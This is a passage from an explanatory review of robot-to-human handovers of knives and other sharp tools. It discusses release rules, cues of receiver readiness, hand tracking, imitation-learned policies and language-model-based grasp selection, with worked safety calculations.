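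Participants rated the 1 N rule slightly higher than probing, even though the robot using it let go before they had a firm grasp in about a third of handovers. Li and colleagues regard the ratings as comparable, and one participant complained that probing sometimes took too long. An engineer choosing a release rule for knives should therefore give much more weight to its failures than to whether people like it.

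### A firm grasp on the wrong part

If a cook reaches past the handle and grabs the exposed blade, the hand can still support the knife's weight and resist movement up and down, so it would pass the robot's test for a firm grasp. The force sensor measures this resistance, but not which part of the knife the hand is holding.

The test movements could cause a cut. If the edge faces down and a finger is underneath, moving the knife down will press the edge into the finger. Even a small force can cut skin if the blade also slides. A robot could avoid this by checking with a camera that the hand is on the handle before it moves the knife. Li and colleagues suggest adding vision, but they tested force sensing alone and reported one success rate for all 30 objects, so their results don't show how well the method works with sharp ones.

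The method may also mistake a strong sideways push for a grasp, because friction between the hand and the object resists vertical movement. The researchers told participants not to move too quickly or forcefully after grasping, but a cook in a hurry may do both.

### Should the robot catch a falling knife?

If the robot lets go too early, it could try to close the gripper again. Ortenzi and colleagues report that human givers rely mainly on sight, not touch, to notice that an object is falling. They also describe a robot that detects a failed handover by measuring the object's acceleration with an optical sensor at the gripper. Gripping again quickly is an obvious improvement for a slipping cup.

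With a knife, the robot has very little time. Suppose it holds a level blade 4 cm deep between pads 2 cm high, with the edge down. The blade clears the pads after falling 3 cm, which takes

√(2 × 0.03 m / 9.81 m/s²) ≈ 0.08 s

Penzotti and Controzzi used a robot hand that updates its control at most 20 times a second, so a single update could take more than half of that time.

Acceleration may not distinguish a falling knife from one that someone is holding loosely. If the cook is holding the handle but the blade end drops, the knife swings around the cook's hand. By a rough estimate, the middle of the blade then accelerates at 80% of the rate of free fall. If the gripper closes at that moment, it stops the blade while the cook's hand may still be moving. If a finger has slipped onto the edge, the edge can slide across it. The gripper could also trap a finger against the blade.

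The review does not describe a test of regrasping with blades, so this danger is an inference, but it suggests that knives need a different rule from cups. The robot should close its gripper again only if it can tell that no hand is touching the knife or about to touch it. Otherwise, it should keep the gripper open and move it away. Handing over the knife just above a chopping board makes a drop less harmful. A 5 cm fall gives the knife only about 0.1 J, a twentieth of the energy from a one-metre fall, and the knife lands on the board instead of someone's foot.

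## How can a robot tell that the receiver is ready?

Force sensors can detect a firm grip on the handle, but they can't show whether the cook is paying attention or watching the knife. Blindfolded participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues could still grasp objects firmly. The sensors also provide no information until the cook touches the knife, and by then the blade is already within reach.

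A robot handing a knife to a cook needs evidence that the cook wants it before holding it out, that the cook is paying attention during the offer, and that the cook's hand is on the handle and clear of the blade before it lets go. Each of these can be true without the others. A guest may watch the robot carry a knife without wanting to take it. A mechanic under a car may hold out a hand for a wrench but be unable to see who is bringing it. A cook reaching for the salt may accidentally put a hand beside the knife's handle.

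### The cues and how a robot senses them

| Cue | How a robot can sense it | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze or head direction | Camera, or markers on the head | The person is attending | The eyes can move while the head stays still |
| Body orientation | Depth camera that tracks the shoulders and hips | The person is available | A cook may face the robot only because the counter is there |
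| Extended hand | Depth camera that tracks the arm | The person wants the object now | The hand may be reaching for something else |
| Hand shape | Close view of the fingers | The hand can take the handle | Fingers hide one another |
| Speech | Microphone | The person wants the object | The request may be out of date or meant for someone else |
| First touch | Force or touch sensors | The hand has arrived | The contact may be accidental or on the blade |

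Head direction is easier to measure than eye direction, but it is less exact. If the cook's face is 70 cm from the knife and the robot's estimate of where they are looking is wrong by 15°, the estimated point shifts by

0.7 m × tan 15° ≈ 0.19 m

The robot could then tell that the cook had turned toward the door, but not whether they were looking at the knife or at an onion beside it.

### What people signal before they reach

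People often settle that a handover will happen before either of them reaches out. Strabala and colleagues filmed 27 pairs of people putting away groceries and packing a picnic basket, with an average of 9.2 handovers per pair. Ten times a second, they labelled where each person was and what that person was looking at. A learning program then searched for sequences of events that came just before someone reached out with an object. A handover followed with a probability of 89% when four conditions held:

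- In the previous three seconds, the giver's hand had not received anything, and neither person had put an object down for the other to pick up.
- The giver was holding an object and wasn't facing away from the receiver.
- The giver turned to face the receiver, and the receiver was looking toward the giver.
- The giver was looking at the object or at the receiver.

The program predicted 82% of the reaches in separate test recordings, which is a better guide to how it would do with new people. A robot would probably do worse, because it would have to measure gaze and position for itself instead of using labels made by people.

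It mattered that both people attended to the same thing, but eye contact wasn't necessary, so a robot needn't wait for the cook to look at its face. Distance didn't help predict a handover either, since some givers began reaching from as far as 3.5 metres away.

These conditions predict what human givers do, but that behavior isn't always safe with a knife. In the same team's smaller study of five pairs, receivers waited with a grasping hand but didn't look at the giver in 7% of trials, and the givers put the object into the hand anyway. The receiver's attention did affect how givers approached, though. They came close before reaching out if the receiver was reading a magazine, but reached while still walking if the receiver was watching.

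### Adding attention to the release decision

Grigore, Eder and colleagues (2013), in *Joint action understanding improves robot-to-human object handover*, tested whether a robot should consider the receiver's attention when it decides to let go. Their robot used a hidden Markov model to estimate the stage of the handover, which sensors can't measure directly, from a series of sensor readings. Adding the person's gaze and head orientation to the decision significantly improved the success rate.

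In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016), Webster, Western and colleagues, who included some of the same researchers, counted the errors of a similar rule on BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body. A motion-capture system tracked the object and the person's head and hand. The robot was to release the object only if the person's head was turned toward the object, their hand was on it and the robot's fingers detected a pull. Otherwise, the robot was to keep hold and end the handover.

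After practising, ten people did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. Seven failed because the person pulled too gently for the robot to detect, three because the tracking system briefly lost the object and misjudged its position, and two because the robot's grip failed. The head-direction test caused no failures.

In ten of the twelve failures, the robot didn't release the object to someone who was ready, which is usually the less dangerous mistake with a knife. The experiment couldn't measure how often the robot would let go for someone who wasn't ready, because every participant looked, held and pulled as instructed. Eight of the ten participants also worked or studied in robotics.

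Before the experiment, Webster and colleagues built a mathematical model in which they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. That sounds reliable, but a robot that checks repeatedly has many chances to be wrong. Suppose that the cook is looking at the handle and touching it but hasn't taken hold, so that only the pull sensor prevents a release. If 5% of its readings are wrong, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false pull in ten readings is

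1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the robot needs three positive readings in a row, the chance falls to at most 8 × 0.05³, or 0.1%. Errors often last longer than one reading, as when a tracking system puts an object in the wrong place, so the improvement would be smaller in practice.

Later systems use cameras instead of markers. In *Robot to Human Object Handover using Vision and Joint Torque Sensor Modalities* (2022), the robot has a depth camera at its hand. It lets go only if one neural network detects the receiver's fingers on the object and another recognises a pull or a hold from the torques in the arm. The preliminary trials had a 98% success rate. This rule checks the hand more directly than a force threshold does, but it doesn't check where the person is looking.

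### What the robot can signal

A robot can also influence when people reach. In a survey by Cakmak and colleagues, which Strabala and colleagues summarise, 50 people looked at 15 pictures of a robot holding a bottled drink and chose what it was doing from six actions. They chose handing over more often than any other action for only four pictures. The robot's arm was extended in all four and in none of the others. In the clearest picture, which 92% recognised as an offer, the robot also held the bottle from the far side and tilted it toward the receiver.

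Cakmak's team then had a robot bring drinks to 24 people and varied the contrast between its carrying and offering poses. People waited less when the poses contrasted strongly. When the poses were similar, some people tried to take the drink too early. Half the participants were doing an attention test on a computer, and they missed an average of 2.5 steps with contrasting poses and 3.5 with similar ones.

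For a knife, avoiding early attempts matters more than saving time. The robot should carry the knife close to its body with its arm folded, and extend the arm only when it is ready to let go. Human givers do something similar. In the study of five pairs, they carried objects in both hands 66% of the time, although none of the objects were heavy, and took one hand off just before offering the object.

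The direction of the robot's head matters too. In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) watched people pass each other water bottles. In 68% of cases, the giver looked at the place where the handover would happen. They then programmed a PR2 robot to hand over bottles with different head movements, and analysed the reactions of 96 people who were new to the task. A sensor at the edge of a table recorded when each person reached across it. The robot's arm stopped moving after 2.02 seconds.

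| Where the robot's head pointed | Average time of the person's reach |
|---|---|
| At the floor | 2.54 s |
| At the handover location | 1.91 s |
| At the handover location, then at the person's face | 2.26 s |

Only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. An earlier reach makes handing over a bottle smoother, but with a knife, a person who reaches at 1.91 seconds is reaching toward a blade that is still moving. Moon and colleagues caution that early reaching may be undesirable, because people may pull hard on an object that the robot isn't ready to release. A robot with a knife could wait until its arm has stopped before turning its head toward the handover location, but Moon and colleagues didn't test this timing.

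In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues studied what happens when the robot signals after the person has taken hold. A robot handed coloured blocks to 32 people and turned its head toward one of two boxes to suggest where each block should go. For one test block, the suggestion went against the block's main colour. 19% of people followed this suggestion when the robot let go as its head began to turn, compared with 63% when it held on for about a second longer, until its head had turned.

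People who experienced the delay also looked at the robot's head for about twice as long over the whole session (50.6 seconds versus 24.7), which would distract someone taking a knife. A few participants instead concentrated on pulling the block free, which would be more dangerous with a blade.

Speech during the exchange can cause a similar problem. In their first trials, Hendrich and colleagues had a robot announce that it was releasing an object and open its gripper only when it had finished speaking. People complained that they had to hold the object for a couple of seconds while the robot still gripped it. If the robot needs to warn the cook about a knife, it should do so before the cook's hand arrives.

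### Following the hand

A typical hand tracker uses a depth camera, which records distance as well as colour. A neural network finds the wrist and finger joints in each image, and software uses the distance readings to calculate their positions in the room. The tracker repeats this many times a second and may predict where the hand will go next.

*Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (2025) describes a robot that uses live observations of a person to guide its handovers. The robot moves between a storage area and a desk where someone is building a birdhouse, with one camera beside the desk and another on its head. It adjusts when the handover starts and when the transfer begins and ends. It also chooses whether to offer the object on the left, in the middle or on the right, and updates that choice as the transfer begins.

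Tracking a hand can show where it is going without showing why. *Object Transfer Point Estimation for Prompt Human to Robot Handovers* (Nemlekar, 2019) predicts where a person will present an object to a robot, but assumes the robot already knows that the person intends a handover. A robot that gives knives can't assume that a person intends a handover just because their hand is moving toward it.

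Even a small delay matters while the hand is moving. In a standard model of smooth reaching, the hand is fastest halfway through the movement, at 1.875 times its average speed. If the cook reaches 50 cm in 0.8 seconds, the top speed is

1.875 × 50 cm / 0.8 s ≈ 117 cm/s

If the tracker's output is 0.1 seconds old, the hand is nearly 12 cm beyond its estimated position, the full length of the handle in the earlier example. The cook will finish the reach in another 0.4 seconds. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to brake, the tracking delay and braking leave only 0.1 seconds for it to decide.

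The camera's view tends to get worse at the most important moment. The robot's arm and gripper can block the camera's view of the hand, as happened in the trials by Meng and colleagues, and the cook's palm can hide the fingers as they close on the handle. Suppose the camera loses sight of the hand halfway through the reach and doesn't find it again until the end. If the software assumes a constant speed, it estimates that the hand has moved another 47 cm, when it has moved only 25 cm. If it keeps the last known position, its estimate is 25 cm short.

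Neither estimate is good enough for releasing a knife, so the robot should stop if it loses track of the hand. A second camera on the other side helps if the arm doesn't block both views. Delay matters much less once the hand is still, so the robot can wait until the hand has settled on the handle before it opens its gripper.

### A cook who looks at a child

Suppose a cook has asked for the knife and reaches for it as the robot holds it out. A child starts climbing onto a chair across the kitchen. The cook turns to look, but the cook's hand keeps moving toward the handle.

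| Cue | What the robot senses | Does it suggest that the cook is ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A request 20 seconds ago, and now words to the child | Only that the cook wanted the knife earlier |
| Body orientation | Shoulders still toward the robot | Yes |
| Extended hand | Moving toward the handle | Yes |
| Hand shape | Open | Yes |
| Head direction | Turned away from the knife | No |
| First touch | Contact somewhere on the knife | Only if the hand is on the handle |

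If the robot only counted the cues, it would probably release the knife. But the position of the hand can't make up for the cook's lack of attention, because the two cues are evidence about different things. BERT 2's rule would correctly prevent the release, since all of its conditions have to hold.

The robot also has to consider what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the cook is ready, W the cost of a wrong release and D the cost of a needless wait. Letting go has the lower expected cost when

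(1 − p)W < pD, or p > W / (W + D)

If dropping a sponge is about as bad as wasting a few seconds, the robot should let go once p exceeds 50%. If releasing a knife too early is 1,000 times as bad as waiting, p has to exceed 99.9%. Evidence that is right 89% of the time would be enough for the sponge but far from enough for the knife.

In this example, the request and the hand might give a 98% probability that the cook is ready, or odds of 49 to 1. If the head sensor is right 95% of the time, a reading that the cook has turned away divides those odds by 19, to about 2.6 to 1, or 72%. These numbers are invented, but the robot should wait unless a wrong release would do very little harm.

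Waiting becomes riskier once the cook has hold of the handle. If the cook pulls while watching the child and the robot resists, the knife may jerk free. The robot should therefore check that the cook is paying attention before their hand reaches the handle. If the cook already has a firm grip and is pulling hard, letting go may be safer, although none of these experiments tested this.

A strict gaze rule would also prevent a robot from handing a tool to a blind person or to the mechanic under the car. They would need another way to show that they are paying attention, such as a spoken reply.

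### What to do when readiness is unclear

If the cook's hand is close to the knife, the robot should hold still, because any movement could cut a finger. But it can't hold a knife out indefinitely in a kitchen where a child is moving about. Waiting is easier for a robot that is taking an object from someone. VentureBeat's *Nvidia researchers use AI to teach robots how to hand objects* describes a robot that stays in a home position until it has a stable estimate of how the person is presenting a block.

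If the receiver's hand isn't close, the robot can pull the knife straight back toward itself and fold its arm, which also shows that it is no longer offering the knife. A robot with a knife should keep its arm folded until the person looks. Strabala and colleagues recommend that a robot that can't find a good moment to interrupt should stand near the person and reach out anyway, which seems reasonable with a cup but not with a knife.

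The robot can also ask whether the cook is ready, which may bring their attention back. BERT 2 announced that it was ready and waited for a spoken reply, but a human operator had to relay it by pressing a key. A robot that interprets speech by itself could mistake "yes, I'm coming", said to the child, for an answer, so it should also check that the cook has turned back to the knife, if the cook can see it.

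A robot waiting for the receiver should not open its gripper just because time has run out. The timed release in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* didn't drop the object, but only because the gripper's large base supported it. A knife held by the blade between two gripper fingers has no such support and could fall.

If the cook still isn't ready, the robot can put the knife down, as a nurse does with a scalpel in a neutral zone. The robot no longer has to judge when the cook's grip is safe, but it must choose a safe place for the knife. If a child is in the kitchen, the chopping board at the edge of the counter may be within reach, so the robot should put the knife farther back or keep hold of it with its arm folded until the cook returns.

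## Do systems trained on human grasps and demonstrations pick up the conventions?

A robot can work out when to offer the knife by watching the cook, but not which way round to hold it. Instead of writing a rule for the orientation, engineers can train a system on recordings of people and hope that it picks up the convention along with the rest of the skill.

One correct handover doesn't show that a system has picked up the convention. It may work only for that knife, or a programmer may have supplied the important step by hand. Better evidence would be that the system, without a written rule, turns the blade away

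- on the objects it was trained with,
- on objects it has never seen, such as a cleaver after training on chef's knives, and
- when usability and hazard avoidance pull apart, as when the cook will only put the knife in a drawer.

The drawer matters because a system could pass the other two tests by learning only to leave free whatever part people use.

### Predicting where the receiver will hold the object

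*ContactHandover* (2024) describes a simulated robot that works in five steps:

1. It photographs the object from 16 viewpoints and builds a model of it from small cubes. A neural network predicts which cubes on the surface a person would touch.
2. Another network proposes grasps for a two-finger gripper and gives each a confidence score S.
3. The robot groups the predicted contacts into clusters and keeps the largest. For each grasp it calculates O, the share of those contacts that the gripper would block, and ranks the grasps by

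   C = λS − (1 − λ)O, with λ = 0.5

4. It picks a handover position between the receiver's waist and shoulder that puts little strain on the receiver's arm.
5. It tries orientations in 45° steps and chooses the one that brings the predicted contacts closest to the receiver's eyes.

Suppose a grasp on a knife's handle has a confidence of 0.9 and blocks 60% of the contacts, while a grasp on the blade has a confidence of 0.4 and blocks none. Their scores are 0.15 and 0.20, so the robot grips the blade. If the blade grasp had a confidence of 0.25, its score would fall to 0.125 and the robot would grip the handle.

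The network in the first step learned only from Brahmbhatt and colleagues' contact maps for the 27 objects that people grasped as if to use them. It therefore learned how receivers hold objects, not how givers do. The researchers wrote the giver's side of the convention into the formulas. The system represents a blade only as a part that people don't touch when they cut.

The researchers judged the result by two metrics. Visibility is the share of recorded human contacts that a camera at the receiver's eyes can see. Reachability is the share that are within the receiver's reach and closer to the receiver than the gripper is. A handover succeeds if the median of each metric over 50 people's contact maps exceeds 50%. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system.

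| Version | Visibility | Reachability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.7% | 90.2% | 68.5% |
| Ignores blocked contacts when grasping | 69.6% | 88.0% | 63.0% |
| Random orientation | 62.0% | 77.2% | 51.1% |
| Both changes | 65.2% | 70.7% | 50.0% |

Turning the object toward the receiver added 17 percentage points to the success rate, while choosing a grasp that leaves room for the receiver's hand added less than 6. Grasp choice added less partly because the gripper often has few options. Most stable grasps on a mug are on the rim, so they leave the handle free anyway. According to *ContactHandover*, a knife's stable grasps can all overlap with the part of the handle that people want, in which case ranking them doesn't help.

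Neither metric would register a blade facing the receiver. Take the knife with the 12 cm handle, and suppose that people's contacts spread evenly along it. The robot grips the last 3 cm and points the tip at the cook. The other 9 cm of handle lies between the gripper and the cook, so the reachability is

9 cm / 12 cm = 75%

If the robot turns the knife so that the tip points back at itself, the gripper comes between the cook and the rest of the handle, and reachability falls to zero. With this grip, the metric therefore scores the dangerous presentation higher. The fifth step could also select it, because swinging the free part of the handle toward the cook's eyes swings the blade toward the cook too. The metric works as intended when the robot grips the blade, because only a handle-first presentation then puts the handle within reach. The published results do not include how often the simulated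 robot pointed a blade at the receiver.

The scores in the table come from the same 27 objects that supplied the training maps. For new objects, the only evidence is pictures, with no count of successes. The pictures are encouraging, as they show that the network predicted contacts around the handles of a hammer, a knife, a spoon, a fork and two screwdrivers.

Scoring visibility has some independent support. *Robot, Pass Me the Tool* (2022), in which 17 people in virtual reality repeatedly took tools from a robot's hand, concluded that a visible handle makes task-oriented handovers easier. This supports the metric as a measure of usability, but doesn't show whether it can detect a hazard.

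### Learning from how people use tools

A robot might also work out how to hand over a tool by watching people use it. Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, in *Task-Oriented Robot-to-Human Handovers in Collaborative Tool-Use Tasks* (2022), trained a robot in simulation on stirring, pushing, cutting, knocking and driving screws, with 20 demonstrations per tool. The demonstrations contained no handovers. The system learned from them which part of a tool touches the object it acts on and how the tool moves. It matched the shape of a new tool to that of a tool it knew.

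The robot uses this knowledge to hand over a tool by following two handwritten rules. It grips the part of the tool that does the work, chosen as the part least likely to be the handle. It then presents the tool in nearly the orientation the person will need to start the task.

The researchers tested the system on a real arm with a spoon and a screwdriver, neither of which it had trained on. They told it what the person would do with each object, such as stir or cut with the spoon or play a xylophone with the screwdriver. In an online survey, 55 people compared the results with handovers that always offered the handle horizontally. They chose the new system's handovers 88% of the time and rated them 4.4 out of 5 for suitability to the task, compared with 3.0. They judged pictures and videos rather than taking objects from the robot themselves.

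This is good evidence that a robot can apply knowledge of how tools are used to new tools. It is also a reason for caution in extending the method to knives, because the raters preferred handovers that broke the rule of pointing the handle toward the receiver whenever the task called for it.

With a chef's knife, the two rules would usually give a safe result. The robot would hold the blade, and the cook would receive the knife with its edge down and its tip pointing away. But a cook who peels an apple with a paring knife draws the edge toward their own thumb, so a robot that presents the knife ready for use could turn the edge toward the cook. If the cook wanted to crack a nut with the butt of the handle, the butt would be the working part, so the robot would hold the knife there and leave the whole blade exposed.

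Qin and colleagues treat following conventions as a separate requirement from suiting the task, and their study doesn't cover it. One convention they mention is that a giver shouldn't touch the tines of a fork. Following their first rule would break this convention, because the tines are the functional part of the fork.

### Learning from the receiver's feedback

Instead of copying anyone, a robot can try different ways of handing something over and ask the receiver how it went. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, did this with a 1.5-litre water bottle. After a handover, the person could score it from 1 to 10 or say whether it was better than another one. The program assumed that every combination of settings i has a hidden value Rᵢ, and that a person prefers i to j with probability

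P(i preferred to j) = Φ( (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / (√2 σ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ measures how noisy people's judgments are. If one combination is better by σ, people should prefer it about 76% of the time. The program estimated the hidden values from the feedback and gradually moved toward better settings. Over five runs, the average estimated score rose from 6.8 to about 8.

The robot could adjust seven settings, none of which controlled which way the bottle faced. Four set how stiffly the arm resisted pushes and twists, two set the distances at which it tracked the person's hand, and one set how the fingers loosened as the load decreased.

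Some of what the robot learned would be sensible with a knife. For instance, it came to keep its fingers closed until the person carried 80% of the bottle's weight, up from half. It also more than halved the arm's resistance to twisting, from 2.75 to 1.29 N·m per radian, so that the bottle turned easily with the person's hand. A knife would turn easily too. The 5 N sideways pull in the earlier example exerts 0.8 N·m on a gripper at the middle of the blade. The arm would then give way by

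0.8 / 2.75 ≈ 0.29 radians, or 17°, before learning

0.8 / 1.29 ≈ 0.62 radians, or 36°, after learning

and the tip, 10 cm from the gripper, would swing about 6 cm instead of 3 cm.

More recent work combines feedback with human examples. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, recorded 1,000 handovers between people in which the receiver was walking. Their robot finds the recorded receiver paths most similar to the current one and moves its gripper along a weighted average of the corresponding givers' movements. Eight people rated its handovers 4.3 out of 5 for comfort, compared with 3.1 for a robot that waited for them to come to a fixed area. It also cut the average handover time from 6.9 to 3.2 seconds.

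The training data left out how people orient an object, which is the most important part of handing over a blade. Motion-capture cameras tracked the object precisely, but the researchers kept only its position, as a stand-in for the giver's wrist. During a handover, the robot's gripper stays horizontal and can turn only about the vertical axis. If those 1,000 recordings had included a knife, the robot would still not have learned which way people pointed it.

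The same team used people's preferences to tune the arm's stiffness and damping, how far ahead it predicted, and the force at which it released the object. People preferred the tuned settings to random ones in 29 of 40 comparisons. The tuned release force was about 7 N, within an allowed range of 5 to 20 N. By the earlier calculation for a late release, a knife that comes free at 7 N would reach nearly 0.9 m/s.

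Feedback can change only the behaviour that a robot's settings control. A cook who was alarmed by a blade would presumably give a low score, but neither program could respond by turning the knife round. The score could only lead it to adjust stiffness, timing or grip. The policy in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, which was trained on a dataset of people and robots working together, has a similar limit because it has no setting for which end of the object comes first.

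### Policies that output the movements directly

A vision-language-action model controls the gripper's position and orientation directly, so it can in principle copy how a demonstrator points a knife. Whether it does so depends on who gave the demonstrations.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *RoboNurse-VLA*, a robot scrub nurse that passes instruments when a surgeon asks for them aloud and holds out a hand. They started from OpenVLA, a general model trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, and added software that outlines the requested instrument and the surgeon's hand. They then trained it on 648 demonstrations with six similar-looking surgical instruments. Scripted programs, not nurses, produced all 648 demonstrations, so if the robot presents instruments correctly, the convention was in the scripts.

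The trained *RoboNurse-VLA* system succeeded in 100% of trials with the hand resting on the table, 95% when the hand moved during the trial and 90% with new instruments similar in shape to the old ones. A handover counted as successful if the person could grasp the instrument by closing their hand where it was, so scissors that arrived points first could count. *RoboNurse-VLA* mentions injuries from sharp metal tips as a reason to build such robots, but does not score which way the tips pointed.

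Without the extra demonstrations, OpenVLA succeeded in 30% of handovers when one instrument lay on the table and 5% when there were six. Two other general models managed 10% or less. What these models had learned from large collections of robot data wasn't enough to hand over instruments reliably, let alone considerately.

*Learning to Assist* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer general model, π0.5, on 100 human demonstrations of each task. In the demonstrations, one person sat at a table assembling a small chair or a radio while another steered the robot by remote control to pass screwdrivers, bolts and other parts. Nobody programmed when to offer a tool or which one, so the model had to infer this from camera images.

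In ten trials of the chair task with a person it hadn't trained with, the model completed every assembly without a reset. In a separate test on the radio task, it learned to handle objects without errors from 20 demonstrations, but needed up to 60 to hand them over reliably. The researchers suspect that the model's original training included no collaboration with people.

The policy also had a fault that would be serious with a knife. Like many such models, π0.5 outputs a short sequence of future movements, here 16 steps covering 1.6 seconds, and carries out several of them before it takes in a new image of the scene. Suppose a demonstrator holds a screwdriver still until the other person puts out a hand half a second later. A training example that starts during the wait also includes the handover movement that follows. From many such examples, the model learns that a handover can follow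 an image of someone who isn't ready. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

To measure premature handovers, the researchers left the robot holding an object for five minutes in front of a person who sat still. When the robot carried out all 16 steps before looking again, it made an average of 2.8 premature handovers. The researchers added a correction that favours movements ending near the places where demonstrators had waited, and pulls the gripper back toward those places. Premature handovers in that condition fell to zero. They report that adding more examples of waiting to the training data can reduce the problem but does not resolve it.

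Sixteen people then assembled the radio with two versions of the robot. One looked again after every 4 steps. The other had the correction and looked again after every 12, which took about 0.8 seconds, the same time as the cook's whole 50 cm reach in the earlier example. The 12-step version was faster and failed less often, and 11 people preferred it. But it bumped people's outstretched hands 8 times in total, compared with once for the 4-step version. No one was hurt, and no one mentioned the bumps in the interviews as a source of discomfort.

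A bump from a gripper is easy to overlook when it holds a bolt, but could cut when it holds a blade. The study counted these contacts, which most of the work described here did not. But it didn't measure which end of the screwdriver reached the hand first, and the robot passed only the kinds of objects it had trained on.

### Should imitation be enough?

Systems trained on human demonstrations should arguably pick up the conventions. People generally hand over knives safely, so recordings of them contain the convention, including details that nobody thinks to write down, such as which way the edge faces. A system that copies them closely enough will do the same without needing a concept of danger. The policy trained by Xu and colleagues learned a good deal about when to help and with what from no more than 100 examples per task.

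Recordings contain people's lapses as well as their good habits. When Brahmbhatt and colleagues told people to hand off a pair of plastic scissors, 38% touched the handles. A robot that reproduced this frequency would touch the handles in almost four handovers out of ten, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't lower that rate. Engineers could remove the bad examples, but they would first have to decide what makes an example bad, which is most of the work of writing a rule.

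Demonstrators rarely let a blade come within a centimetre of someone's wrist, so the data contain few examples of how to recover from a near miss. A policy that drifts slightly off course can reach a situation unlike anything in its training. Xu and colleagues observed a harmless version of this: small errors during waiting moved the gripper away from its usual place until the robot began a handover that nobody had asked for. Their correction shows that engineers can deal with a known failure after training, but also that imitation alone wasn't enough, even for timing. No experiment here tested whether a trained policy would move a blade out of a dangerous position.

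Grippers also hold things differently from hands, so a robot that copies the position of a person's hand may not be able to hold the knife there. *ContactHandover* gives this objection some support, because its robot had information about which part of the knife the person wanted and could still end up gripping that part. Remote control avoids the mismatch because the demonstrator has to find a grip that works for the robot. However, a person steering a gripper remotely may settle for any grasp that holds, and may not present a tool as they would by hand. None of these studies compared how people present tools by remote control and by hand.

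It is less clear how much harm comes from counting a handover as successful whenever the object is transferred. Imitation learning trains a policy to match the demonstrator's movements, not to maximise a success rate, so a poor metric doesn't directly teach it to offer the blade. But the metric does affect which version the researchers keep and what they find out about it. Two versions of a robot nurse could both score 100% even if one delivered every instrument points first and the other delivered them all handle first.

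None of these experiments included a case where usability and hazard avoidance disagree, but for some systems the published method allows a prediction. *ContactHandover* doesn't take the receiver's task into account, so it would treat a knife to be put away in a drawer like a knife for chopping and try to offer the handle. It would do so without having learned anything about blades. A piece of broken glass would reveal that gap, because the network would predict that a person will touch some part of the glass, and the robot would keep that part clear and hold the glass out to be taken despite its sharp edge.

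## Can language and vision-language models supply the conventions?

Many cookery guides and safety leaflets advise people to pass a knife handle first, so this advice presumably appears many times in a large language model's training data. An engineer might hope to get the convention from such a model without recording handovers or labelling handles. But the robot can break the rule even when the model states it correctly, because software still has to find the blade in a camera image, choose a grip that the gripper can manage, turn the knife and carry it past the recipient's arm. A mistake in any of these steps can leave the tip pointing at the recipient.

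### Taking the instruction from the receiver

The simplest approach is to let the person state which part they want. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Chen, Avula and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person looks at a picture of a cluttered table on a monitor and asks aloud for an object. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, identifies the object's name. A grammar program then checks whether the request mentions a part and determines whether the person or the robot should hold it. If the person asks for a frying pan "so I can hold the handle", the robot leaves the handle free.

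The researchers tested this on 100 objects in 50 random scenes. The robot chose an acceptable grip 92% of the time when the request named a part and 76% of the time when it didn't. When the request names no part, the software predicts a hand position from the object's shape, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the drop to these predictions. They write that a robot should grasp sharp objects by the blade because people prefer the handle, but no step in the software they describe contains that rule.

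One of the paper's example requests is "Give me the knife by its handle", and its table correctly reserves the handle for the person. But the paper's grammar rule assigns the named part to the robot when "me" depends on the verb, as it does in "give me". Applied literally, this rule would make the robot hold the handle and offer the blade. The example may depend on a detail missing from the description, but which end of a knife the robot offers shouldn't depend on how a program parses a pronoun.

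The system also tracks where on the monitor the person is looking. In scenes that often contained several copies of an object, it picked the right one 48% of the time from words alone, 83% from gaze alone and 96% from both. This would help in a kitchen with three similar knives. But the robot moved its gripper to the same fixed pose near the person for every object, so which way a blade pointed would depend on how the gripper had picked it up.

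### Inferring the part from the task

People rarely say which part of a knife they want. Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Handover*, use a language model to infer it from what the person is about to do. Their system works in five steps:

1. The person names the object and the task, such as a knife for cutting. The language model describes how the person will do the task, lists the object's parts, and decides which part the person should hold and which the robot should hold.
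2. An image program marks the parts in a photograph. A depth camera supplies their positions and sizes, which the language model uses to correct wrong labels and find missing parts.
3. A grasp planner proposes grips based on the object's shape.
4. The language model receives a written list of these grips, the positions of the parts and the name of the part that the person needs. It picks one grip.
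5. The robot picks up the object and turns it toward the person according to a rule that the researchers wrote.

The researchers tested two OpenAI models, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1-preview from September 2024. Both are old, so their scores are better evidence of where this kind of system fails than of what a current model could do.

In the first step, both models described every ordinary task correctly in all ten attempts. They were less reliable at deciding where the robot should hold the object. For a group of harder objects that included scissors, pliers and a stapler, GPT-4o chose the correct part for the robot to hold 62% of the time, and o1-preview did so 87% of the time. For example, GPT-4o described stapling correctly but chose the middle of the stapler's base for the robot to hold, which would get in the person's way.

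The researchers then judged which grips kept clear of the part the person needed. The full system used GPT-4o to choose among the grips. One alternative was a simple rule that used the same named parts and avoided the one the person needed. Another was GraspGPT, a 2023 system that uses a language model's descriptions to relate new objects to familiar ones but does not consider what the receiver will do next.

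| How the robot's grip was chosen | Acceptable grips |
|---|---|
| Grasp planner alone | 49% |
| GraspGPT | 53% |
| Simple rule that avoids the person's part | 74% |
| Full *LLM-Handover* system | 79% |
| Language model with perfect inputs | 98% |
| Language model with perfect inputs, but person's part not named | 80% |

Most of the improvement over the planner comes from working out which part the person needs and finding it in the image. With that information, the simple rule reaches 74%. Letting the language model choose the grip adds only five percentage points, or about 12 grips in 240, and some of that gain could be due to chance.

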